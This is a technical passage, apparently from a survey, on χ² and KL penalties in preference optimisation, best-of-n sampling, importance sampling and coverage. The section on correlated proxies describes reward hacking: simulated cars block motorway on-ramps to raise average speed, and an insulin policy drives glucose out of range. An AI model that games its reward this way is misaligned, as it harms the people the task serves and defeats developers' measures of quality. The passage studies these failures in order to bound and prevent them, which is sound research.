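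In 2023, Wang and colleagues used the formula for r to extend DPO to many f-divergences, a method known as f-DPO (described in Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*). The extension requires f′ to be undefined at zero, as log w is, so that the optimum gives some probability to every response the base model can produce. The χ² penalty does not meet this condition, so its optimum can give low-reward responses zero probability, and a response's reward cannot be recovered from a ratio of zero.

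### χ²-Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues solve this problem by adding some KL divergence back to the penalty. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), uses the same human comparisons as DPO but changes the formula that converts the likelihood ratio into a reward.

1. In DPO, β log w serves as the reward, so the reward difference between the preferred response y₊ and the rejected response y₋ is β[log w(y₊) − log w(y₋)]. The DPO loss is lowest when these differences make the human choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry assumption.
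2. χPO uses the combined penalty f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 + w log w, which is half of χ² plus KL. Its slope is w + log w. The logarithm falls without limit as w approaches zero, so the optimum never cuts a response off.
3. χPO therefore replaces log w with w + log w in the DPO loss. It also clips each reward difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward and the smallest is 0.

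The change takes one line of code. The KL weight can be much smaller than the χ² weight without affecting the theory, as long as it is above zero.

The new function greatly reduces the largest ratio at the optimum. Because w averages 1 over the base model's responses, at least one response has a ratio of at most 1, and for that response w + log w is at most 1. Since w + log w differs by at most R/β between any two responses, no ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. The same argument for KL gives a limit of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for DPO.

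### A guarantee that depends on one policy's coverage

For any policy π′ with coverage coefficient C′, Huang and colleagues prove that after training on n comparisons with a suitable β, the χPO policy's average gold reward is at most a constant times √(C′/n) below that of π′. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons, and keeping it the same for a policy with ten times the coverage coefficient takes ten times as many.

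DPO has no such guarantee. The number of comparisons it needs can depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, even when the base model's responses cover π′ well. That coefficient is extremely large for a language model.

The proof treats r̂ = β(w + log w) as the reward model implied by the trained policy. Fitting the comparisons makes the mean squared error of r̂ on base-model responses, ε², roughly proportional to 1/n. The trained policy is also the exact optimum of the penalised objective with r̂ as the reward, so on that objective it does at least as well as π′. Two errors remain:

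- The penalised objective may undervalue π′. The reward error contributes at most ε√C′, and the penalty contributes at most a constant times βC′.
- The reward model may overvalue the trained policy. Its overestimate of the gain is at most ε√χ², but the policy has also paid a penalty of at least (β/2)χ².

For the trained policy, the overestimate minus the penalty satisfies

ε√χ² − (β/2)χ² ≤ ε²/(2β)

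because the left side is a quadratic in √χ² that peaks at √χ² = ε/β. The trained policy's own coverage coefficient has dropped out, which is why only C′ appears in the final guarantee. If the penalty were βKL, this step would fail, since χ² can be enormous when KL is tiny, as it was for model A. Raising β increases the first error and reduces the second.

A small example from the paper shows the difference. It has four possible responses and n = 1,000 training comparisons. The last two columns give the optimal policies for the mistaken reward when β = 0.05.

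| Response | Base model | Gold reward | Mistaken reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.45% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.52% |
| Useless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |

In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears, so the correct and mistaken rewards fit the data equally well and training may settle on the mistaken one. If it does, DPO gives the rare, bad response 95.7% of the time and earns an average gold reward of 0.02, while χPO earns 0.497, almost as much as always giving the ordinary response. DPO also cuts the probability of the ordinary response, the best in the data, from 50% to 4.3%. Huang and colleagues connect this drop to reports that DPO often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

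A larger β would help DPO here. At β = 0.145, DPO gives the ordinary response 94% of the time and falls short of 0.5 by 0.03, about ten times the shortfall of χPO at β = 0.05. The paper extends the example to a more complex case in which DPO fails at every β.

The guarantee holds only if the model can represent the optimal policy and its implied rewards have a limited range. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with R. People's choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee based on one policy's coverage alone. They give an iterative version of χPO for this case, which requires a stronger condition on coverage.

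### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They used Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter language model already trained on example summaries. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat baseline summaries. The table gives average win rates and standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
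|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With the standard DPO settings (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), DPO and χPO perform about equally well. DPO gets worse with longer training and collapses at the lower β, while χPO stays between 48% and 57% throughout. A developer who cannot tune β carefully would therefore benefit considerably from χPO.

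The experiment does not show that χ² is better than an equally strong KL penalty. Both methods used the same β, but χPO adds a χ² penalty to the full KL penalty, so its policies ended with much lower KL divergences than DPO's. A DPO run with a larger β might have stayed just as close to the base model and avoided the same collapse. Comparing win rates at equal KL, over a range of β for each method, would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

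### When the proxy is only correlated with quality

The analysis of χPO assumes a reward fitted to human comparisons, but designers also write proxy rewards by hand. For example, the designer of a self-driving car controller might reward average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation ρ with the gold reward over the base policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower gold reward than the base policy.

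In the traffic simulator, the optimised cars block the on-ramps to a motorway. This speeds up traffic on the motorway and raises the average speed, but the cars on the ramps never finish their journeys. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a correlation measured on human-like driving can't be used to predict what happens when cars do.

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for reward gains also works here. Let P and G be the proxy and gold rewards, shifted and scaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the gold reward does not account for is P − ρG, which has variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². Its average under π is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives

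E_π[G] ≥ (1/ρ)·[E_π[P] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

The right-hand side contains no gold rewards from the new policy. If it is above zero, the gold reward has improved.

Suppose the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the proxy is Gaussian, and we apply best-of-n to it. Best-of-5 raises the proxy by 1.16 standard deviations with a χ² of 1.78, which guarantees a gold gain of 0.45 standard deviations. Best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77 standard deviations, but χ² rises to 7.3 and the guaranteed gain drops to 0.19. By best-of-25 the bound is negative, so the correlation alone no longer rules out a decline in the gold reward. If the two rewards were jointly Gaussian, the gold reward would keep rising at 0.8 times the rate of the proxy.

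The bound leads directly to a training objective:

maximise E_π[proxy reward] − λ√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. The base policy scores zero on the lower bound, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot have a lower gold reward than the base policy.

A developer needs some gold rewards to estimate ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a fitted reward model's mean squared error is at most 10% of the gold reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

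There may also be no policy for which the bound guarantees an improvement. With a single prompt and bounded rewards, making each response 1 + δP times as likely, for a small δ, always gives a positive bound. With many prompts, much of the proxy's variation may come from differences between prompts, which the policy cannot control. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues give an example where some policy would raise both rewards but the bound is not positive for any policy.

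A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), criticises this method for optimising against one fixed proxy, and instead trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

### Action distributions and occupancy measures

In tasks with many steps, the bound applies to the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces over time, usually with less weight on later steps. The standard KL penalty instead compares action probabilities in each situation. These comparisons can give very different results, because slight changes in each action may gradually lead to situations that the base policy never reaches.

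Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that controls a simulated diabetic patient's insulin. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over steps, can guarantee an improvement in gold reward. In their construction, suppose the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving a good state at each step and can never return. A new policy with a 2% chance of leaving has a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.004 nats at each step in the good state. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends a third less discounted time there. If both chances of leaving and the gap between the discount factor and 1 shrink in proportion, the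 divergence per step can be made as small as desired while the new policy still loses about a third of that time.

For a chatbot that writes one response to each prompt, the whole response can count as a single action, which makes the two kinds of divergence equal. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the tools and the user also affect what happens next.

Occupancy measures rarely have a formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The network's output estimates the log-ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures, which they use to calculate the penalty.

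### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin control, RLHF and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the gold reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy reward. The table shows the median gold reward over five random seeds, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

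| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
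| States only, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States only, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |

Changing what the penalty compares often mattered more than changing the divergence. In insulin control, penalising differences in actions did not improve on the base policy with either divergence, while switching to the occupancy of states and actions cut the losses by about a third with both. In the tomato world, χ² was clearly better than KL. In the pandemic simulator, KL on states alone gave the best median. In traffic, χ² on states alone barely beat the base policy, while KL on states alone had a better median but varied greatly between seeds.

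The RLHF column is the most relevant to language models, and the difference between χ² and KL there is small. χ² scored 16.94, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across seeds, and KL scored 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs were more consistent, but five seeds are not enough to establish that χ² has a higher average.

This is a fairer comparison than the summarisation experiment, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths for each method and reported the one with the highest gold reward. They also found that χ² worked well over a wider range of strengths, which matters more when the gold reward is unavailable, as it usually is to developers. The comparison still changes two things at once, because the χ² runs penalised the square root of the divergence and the KL runs penalised the divergence itself.

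### Training only on successes

Some developers limit χ² divergence without deliberately choosing to. A common way to improve a language model is to sample many responses, keep those that succeed, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successful samples solves an optimisation problem with a χ² trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move from the base policy.

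The proof is short for a single decision. Let s(a) be the probability of success after action a, and let m be its average under the base policy. By Bayes' rule, the successful samples contain action a with probability π0(a)·s(a)/m, so imitating them gives a likelihood ratio of w = s/m. For any policy whose χ² is at most Γ, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

E_π[s] − m = E_π0[(w − 1)(s − m)] ≤ √Γ·√Var(s)

and a policy reaches this maximum only if w − 1 is proportional to s − m. Imitating successes gives w − 1 = (s − m)/m, which is proportional. It is therefore the best possible policy within its own χ² distance, Γ = Var(s)/m².

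The relative gain in success, (E_π[s] − m)/m, also equals Var(s)/m². If two equally common actions succeed 10% and 90% of the time, imitating successes gives a χ² of 0.64 and raises the success rate by 64%, from 50% to 82%. If they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, χ² is 0.0001 and the success rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%, whereas always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5%. Imitating successes is therefore cautious, and when it fails, it does so because it hardly changes the policy.

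In text generation, the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far. Russo shows that the relative advantage of the new choice of token equals its χ² divergence at every point in a response. Over whole responses, the trust region weights each point by how often successful samples reach it. The solution maximises a first-order approximation to the gain in success rate, and the actual success rate never falls.

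This suggests using χ² to check how much training has achieved. A developer can estimate it by running the old and new models on the successful samples already collected, without generating or grading new responses. A small value means that training has achieved little.

A χ² trust region has a different shape from the one in Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits KL(π0‖π). Suppose a base policy chooses three actions with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. A new policy that always chooses the first action has a χ² divergence of 1.04 from the base, and one that always chooses the third has a divergence of 49. KL(π0‖π) is infinite in both cases, because the new policy gives zero probability to actions that the base policy sometimes takes. A χ² limit can therefore allow a policy to stop taking common actions while restricting how much probability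 it moves to rare ones.

Russo's results are theoretical and mostly concern exact imitation. For text generation, he also shows that if the trained model's loss on successful samples exceeds the minimum by Δ nats per response, its success rate differs from the ideal by at most √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 nats could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

The guarantee applies to whatever the developer counts as success. When rewards are continuous, developers often count every response above a threshold as a success. Russo shows that the resulting gain in true reward, relative to using an unbiased definition of success, equals how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions multiplied by the correlation between the threshold's ranking of actions and the true ranking.

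He illustrates the trade-off with 100 options. One reliably earns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often earn close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option and improves the policy far more than the unbiased definition does. At very high thresholds, the successes come mainly from the volatile options, and imitating them lowers the average reward.

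## How many base-model samples would reproduce the fine-tuned model?

Suppose a developer can sample only from the base model but can compute the likelihood ratio w of any response. She can imitate the fine-tuned model by discarding or reweighting base-model responses, and the number of responses she needs is another measure of how far apart the two models are. Getting an exact sample by discarding responses takes about exp(D_∞) draws. Estimating an average by reweighting takes up to exp(D_2) times as many samples as it would with the fine-tuned model, and often only about exp(KL) times as many.

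### Rejection sampling

Let M be the largest likelihood ratio, so that M = exp(D_∞). Rejection sampling works as follows:

1. Draw a response y from the base model.
2. Keep it with probability w(y)/M. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

The chance of drawing y and keeping it is π0(y)·w(y)/M, which equals π(y)/M. The kept responses therefore follow the fine-tuned model's distribution exactly. Summing over all responses gives an acceptance probability of 1/M, so each kept response takes M draws on average.

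The developer can save draws by choosing a smaller M and always keeping responses whose ratio exceeds it. These responses then appear less often than they would under the fine-tuned model. The total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the fine-tuned model is at most P_π(w > M), the probability that the fine-tuned model gives a response whose ratio exceeds M.

### Importance sampling and effective sample size

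A developer who needs only an average, such as the fine-tuned model's error rate, doesn't have to discard anything. Importance sampling draws n responses from the base model and weights each one by its likelihood ratio:

estimate of E_π[f] = (1/n)·Σ w(y_i)·f(y_i)

The estimate is correct on average, since E_π0[w·f] = E_π[f]. Its variance is (E_π0[w²f²] − E_π[f]²)/n. If f lies between −1 and 1, this is at most E_π0[w²]/n, which equals exp(D_2)/n. With n responses drawn directly from the fine-tuned model, the variance would be at most 1/n. So n reweighted responses have the same worst-case variance bound as n/exp(D_2) direct ones, and n/exp(D_2) is called the effective sample size. The quantity exp(D_2) is the fine-tuned model's coverage coefficient.

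According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), importance sampling is accurate for every bounded f when n is much larger than exp(D_2). It also finds that when the two distributions move steadily apart, for example because a measurement becomes more precise, performance depends on whether n grows faster or slower than exp(D_2).

Training methods that reuse responses from an earlier version of a policy face this problem at each update. In *Trust Region Constrained Measure Transport in Path Space for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Blessing, Berner and colleagues (2025) limit each update to a small KL divergence ε, partly to control the variance of the weights. That variance is χ², which is at least exp(KL) − 1. For small updates they typically observe a variance of about 2ε, as a Taylor expansion predicts if every ratio is close to 1. But a KL limit alone does not guarantee a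 small variance. Model A, which raised a rare kind of output from one in a billion to one in a thousand, has a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats and a χ² of about 1,000.

### When exp(KL) samples are enough

A calculation based on variance can greatly exaggerate the number of samples needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient if the log-ratio L usually stays close to its mean. With n = exp(KL + t) samples, for any t above 0, the average absolute error of the estimate is at most

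‖f‖·[e^(−t/4) + 2√P_π(L > KL + t/2)]

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square of f over the fine-tuned model's responses.

The two terms come from splitting the responses at the ratio a = exp(KL + t/2). Responses with ratios up to a contribute a variance of at most a‖f‖²/n, whose square root is e^(−t/4)·‖f‖. Responses with larger ratios may be missing from the sample. They contribute at most ‖f‖·√P_π(L > KL + t/2) to the true average, and the factor of 2 allows for an equal error in the estimate.

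With n = exp(KL − t) samples, importance sampling can fail even when f is 1 for every response. The correct average is then 1, but if L stays near its mean, the estimate will usually be far too low because the base model has not yet produced the responses that make up most of the fine-tuned model's output.

One of their examples can be described with coins. Let the base model be 100 flips of a fair coin, and the fine-tuned model 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which gives an estimate of about 3,700 samples. D_2 is 14.8 nats, which gives an estimate of 2.8 million. Sequences with around 84 heads contribute most of the second moment of w, although the biased coin gives 84 or more heads in only about 1 in 1,000 sequences. Rejection sampling would need 4·10¹⁴ draws per accepted sequence, because that number is set by the largest value of w,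 which occurs at 100 heads.

The figure of 3,700 is rough because L has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats. KL and D_2 are more clearly separated for 1,000 flips, where KL is 82 nats, D_2 is 148 nats and the standard deviation of L is 12 nats.

The KL estimate can also be much too low if L does not stay near its mean. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a base distribution that is uniform over N outcomes and a target that puts about half its probability on one of them. With N = 1,000,000, the log-ratio is 13.1 for that outcome and −0.7 for the others. The target gives these two values about equal weight, so KL is 6.2 nats and exp(KL) is only 500. But importance sampling needs far more than a million samples, because smaller samples usually miss the outcome that holds half the target's probability.

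### The cost of reproducing model A

The following table applies these results to model A.

| What the developer wants | Base-model samples needed | For model A |
|---|---|---|
| An exact sample | exp(D_∞) per sample | 1,000,000 |
| The same worst-case variance for an average | exp(D_2) times as many | 1,001 |
| An average that is usually accurate | about exp(KL) times as many | 1 |

Rejection sampling takes a million draws from the base model to produce one response that is indistinguishable from model A's own. That response will probably be ordinary, since only one in 1,000 of model A's responses is of the rare kind. The base model could have supplied an ordinary response in a single draw, but rejection sampling discards almost all ordinary responses to get the proportion of rare ones right.

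The factor of 1,001 applies to the sample size needed to guarantee a given root-mean-square error. With 10,000 responses from model A, this error is at most 0.01 for every function with values between 0 and 1, but a developer who reweights base-model responses needs 10 million for the same guarantee. About 99% of samples that size do not contain the rare output, and leaving it out changes the average by at most 0.001. In the other 1%, the rare output appears, usually once, with a weight of a million, and can shift the estimate by 0.1. These occasional large errors account for nearly all of the worst-case variance.

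A developer who can accept a small chance of such an error needs almost no extra responses. With 10,000 base-model responses, she will almost certainly see no rare output, and her estimate will be nearly as accurate as one from 10,000 of model A's responses. Model A's log-ratio is near zero for 99.9% of its responses, so KL gives the right number of base-model responses for estimating averages that do not depend on the remaining 0.1%.

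Estimating the probability of the rare output itself takes a different number of samples from any of these three. An estimate of zero is within 0.001 of the correct probability, but it is useless to someone who wants to know how often the model does something dangerous. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the probability of an event S to within a small percentage takes about exp(KL(π_S‖π0)) samples, where π_S is the fine-tuned model's distribution over responses in S, provided, as before, that the log-ratio between π_S and π0 is concentrated. If model A keeps the relative frequencies of the rare outputs unchanged, this comes to a billion samples, about as many as it takes to see one rare output from the base model. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same sample size for rare events in a different way and describes how the estimates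 behave when the sample is too small.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so the number of samples is known in advance. The likelihood ratio of a response under best-of-n to that under the base model is w = n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of base-model responses with lower rewards. Mroueh derives the divergences between best-of-n and the base model by replacing rewards with exponential random variables. If rewards vary continuously, −log(1 − u) increases with the reward and has an Exp(1) distribution over base-model responses. Choosing the best of n responses is then the same as choosing the largest of n independent Exp(1) variables.

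For a response chosen by best-of-n, u is at most v with probability vⁿ, because all n draws must fall below v. This makes −log u an exponential variable with mean 1/n, and the log-ratio becomes

L = log n − ((n − 1)/n)·T

where T follows an Exp(1) distribution. Since T averages 1, the mean of L is the familiar KL formula. Averaging exp(sL) gives n^s/(1 + s(n − 1)/n), which leads to the formula for D_α. At order 2, it is log[n²/(2n − 1)].

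The formula for L also shows that L never exceeds log n and that its mean is less than 1 nat below that maximum, so the divergences of all orders from 1 to infinity lie within 1 nat of each other. For n = 100, KL is 3.6 nats, D_2 is 3.9 and D_∞ is 4.6. The corresponding sample counts are 37, 50 and 100. Rejection sampling would therefore need 100 draws on average to reproduce best-of-100, the same number that best-of-100 uses.

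The long tail of L is on the left and consists of low-scoring responses that best-of-n almost never returns. KL in the other direction, KL(π0‖π), averages over these responses and equals n − 1 − log n, which is 94 nats for n = 100.

These formulas are exact if no two responses have the same reward and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its reward distribution cannot be continuous, and the formulas are then upper bounds. Mroueh proves this with the data processing inequality, assuming that the same random procedure can turn a reward back into a response for both the base model and best-of-n. Choosing at random among tied responses satisfies this assumption.

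The bounds can be loose when many responses have the same reward. Suppose 10% of a base model's answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Best-of-100 is almost always correct, but each correct answer becomes only 10 times as common. The Rényi divergence of every order from 1 upwards is therefore about 2.3 nats, while the upper bounds are 3.6 for KL and 4.6 for D_∞.

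### The coverage profile

A single divergence compresses the distribution of the log-ratio into one number. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the whole upper tail instead. Their coverage profile is the probability, under a target distribution, that the target gives a response at least N times as much probability as the model does:

Cov_N = P_target(target(y)/model(y) ≥ N)

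The target π is either the distribution of the pre-training data or a policy that performs some task well. The denominator is the pre-trained model π0, which later serves as the base model for fine-tuning. In the notation used here, the profile Cov_N is P_π(L ≥ log N). A fine-tuned model could be the target, but the paper's experiments compare pre-trained models with the data. A low Cov_N is good because it means that few of the target's responses are hard to find by sampling from the pre-trained model.

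Chen and colleagues show that when a program can check answers perfectly, best-of-N with a number of samples proportional to N falls short of the target policy's success rate by at most roughly Cov_N. They also show that best-of-N needs good coverage to succeed. The data can include wrong answers. If 10% of the data's responses to a task are correct, a coverage failure of ε relative to the data becomes at most 10ε relative to the correct responses, with the threshold N adjusted by the same factor of 10.

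A small KL divergence limits the profile, but only weakly. Because w averages 1 over the base model's responses, KL equals E_π0[w log w − w + 1], and the quantity inside the brackets is never negative. Keeping only the responses with w ≥ N gives

KL ≥ E_π[(L − 1)·1(w ≥ N)] ≥ (log N − 1)·Cov_N

and so Cov_N ≤ KL/(log N − 1) whenever N is above e. To bring this bound down to ε, N has to be about exp(KL/ε).

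An exponential moment gives a bound that falls as a power of N. Applying Markov's inequality to w^s gives

Cov_N ≤ E_π[w^s]/N^s = (exp(D_(1+s))/N)^s

At order 2, the bound is exp(D_2)/N. The table shows the limits on Cov_N when each divergence is 1 nat.

| Divergence equal to 1 nat | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 17% | 7.8% |
| D_1.5 | 5.2% | 0.16% |
| D_2 | 0.27% | 2.7·10⁻⁶ |
| D_3 | 7.4·10⁻⁶ | 7.4·10⁻¹² |

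If D_2 is 1 nat, 272 base-model samples are enough to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, but if KL is 1 nat, the same guarantee requires 7·10⁴³ samples.

The order-2 moment bound is useful only when N is larger than exp(D_2). Model A's coverage profile is 0.1% for every N from 1 to a million, and zero for larger N. At N = 1,000, the order-2 bound exceeds 100% and gives no information, while the KL bound gives 0.22%. At N = 1,000,000, both bounds are almost equal to the true value of 0.1%. A developer who knows both divergences should use whichever bound is lower for the number of samples she can draw.

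Both bounds can also fail when the coverage profile is good. Suppose a model learns the probability of a rare response by counting how often it appears among n training examples. If the response never appears, the model gives it zero probability, which makes KL and every higher order infinite, however rare the response is. But a missing response probably makes up no more than about 1/n of the data, and Cov_N cannot exceed that share because it counts only the response's probability.

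### Sequence length and the choice of checkpoint

Chen and colleagues tested the difference by training language models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task. They knew the exact distribution of the training data, so they could compute both KL(data‖model) and the coverage profile. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile showed no dependence on length.

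Their theory gives the same contrast for a simple class of models that predict one token at a time. With n training examples of H tokens each, the KL divergence can be at least H/(4n) with probability 25% or more, whichever model in the class the training method selects. For next-token prediction, the bound on the coverage profile depends on H only through a logarithm. One reason is that an unfamiliar sequence can increase the KL divergence by an amount proportional to H, but counts only once towards the coverage profile.

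A second experiment measured Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, at different checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). KL improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. KL and the coverage profile predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile was the better predictor for large N, where the checkpoint with the lowest KL was not the best one to sample from.

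For real text, nobody knows the probabilities of the data distribution, so a developer cannot compute the coverage profile directly. Chen and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by a tournament that needs only the candidates' own probabilities:

1. For each pair of checkpoints, count how often the rival gives a held-out response at least N times as much probability as the candidate does.
2. Record each candidate's worst result against any rival.
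3. Choose the candidate whose worst result is lowest.

In the graph task, the tournament chose checkpoints with higher Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. This is good evidence that the tail of the log-ratio matters for repeated sampling, but it comes from one synthetic task with a perfect checker. The result also concerns divergence between the data and a pre-trained model, so it does not show that the coverage profile is a better way to monitor fine-tuning.

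### When more samples make the answer worse

Without a perfect checker, a larger sample also creates more chances for the reward model to score a response wrongly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this problem for a reward model whose mean squared error on base-model responses is ε². They compare each method with a policy that has a high gold reward and a coverage coefficient C. Even with unlimited sampling, no method can guarantee that its gold reward falls short of that policy's by less than ε√C/4.

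Up to constant factors, best-of-n's shortfall in gold reward is at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

where rewards range from 0 to R. The first term falls as n grows, because the sample becomes more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as common, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on reward error becomes ε√n. Huang and colleagues prove that this deterioration can really happen.

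In some cases, best-of-n's shortfall is of order ε^(2/3) even with the ideal n, while the best possible method would achieve order ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would then reduce best-of-n's shortfall by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Best-of-n does better if the comparison policy's largest likelihood ratio, M′, is small, and not just its average ratio. With a suitable n, the shortfall is about ε√M′, up to a logarithmic factor.

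Best-of-n uses one number to control both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the χ² penalty from χPO without any training. It aims to sample from the policy with

w(y) = max{(r(y) − λ)/β, 0}

where r is the learned reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The procedure has three steps:

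1. Draw n responses from the base model, score them, and choose λ so that w averages 1 over the sample.
2. Go through base-model responses one at a time, keeping each with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R − λ)/β.
3. Return the first response kept, or one further base-model response if the procedure rejects all n.

Under the χ² penalty, as with χPO, no likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and base models exceeds 1 + R/β, so rejection sampling needs roughly R/β draws from the base model. Sampling from the KL-penalised policy this way can take up to exp(R/β) draws.

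With β = ε/√C, the method's shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the lower limit for any method. Increasing n beyond the required number does not weaken this guarantee, but accuracy can still fall as n grows if it starts out better than the guarantee. Choosing the ideal β requires knowing ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

Other samplers can approximate the KL-penalised policy, but its largest likelihood ratio to the base model, M, still determines how many draws they need. In *ExpBoN*, Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026) divide the reward of each of n draws by β, add independent Exp(1) noise and return the response with the highest total. The output follows the KL-penalised policy exactly with probability 1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, which is also the probability that rejection sampling accepts at least one of n draws. In their three-response example, M is 3.9, and 10 draws give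 an exact sample about 95% of the time. The output distribution's KL divergence from the base model never exceeds log n. Liu and colleagues warn that if the reward model is badly wrong, reaching the target policy faster does not help and may make overoptimization worse.

### Best-of-n and pessimism on maths and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), and maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small open-weight language model. Four reward models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model, using n = 8,192 for best-of-n and the best β for InferenceTimePessimism.

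| Task and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
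| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

Pessimism has the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences are too small to be statistically significant. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n is less accurate than the base model. As n increased in that setting, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while pessimism's kept improving or levelled off. With the Llama reward model, the methods are practically equal on all three tasks.

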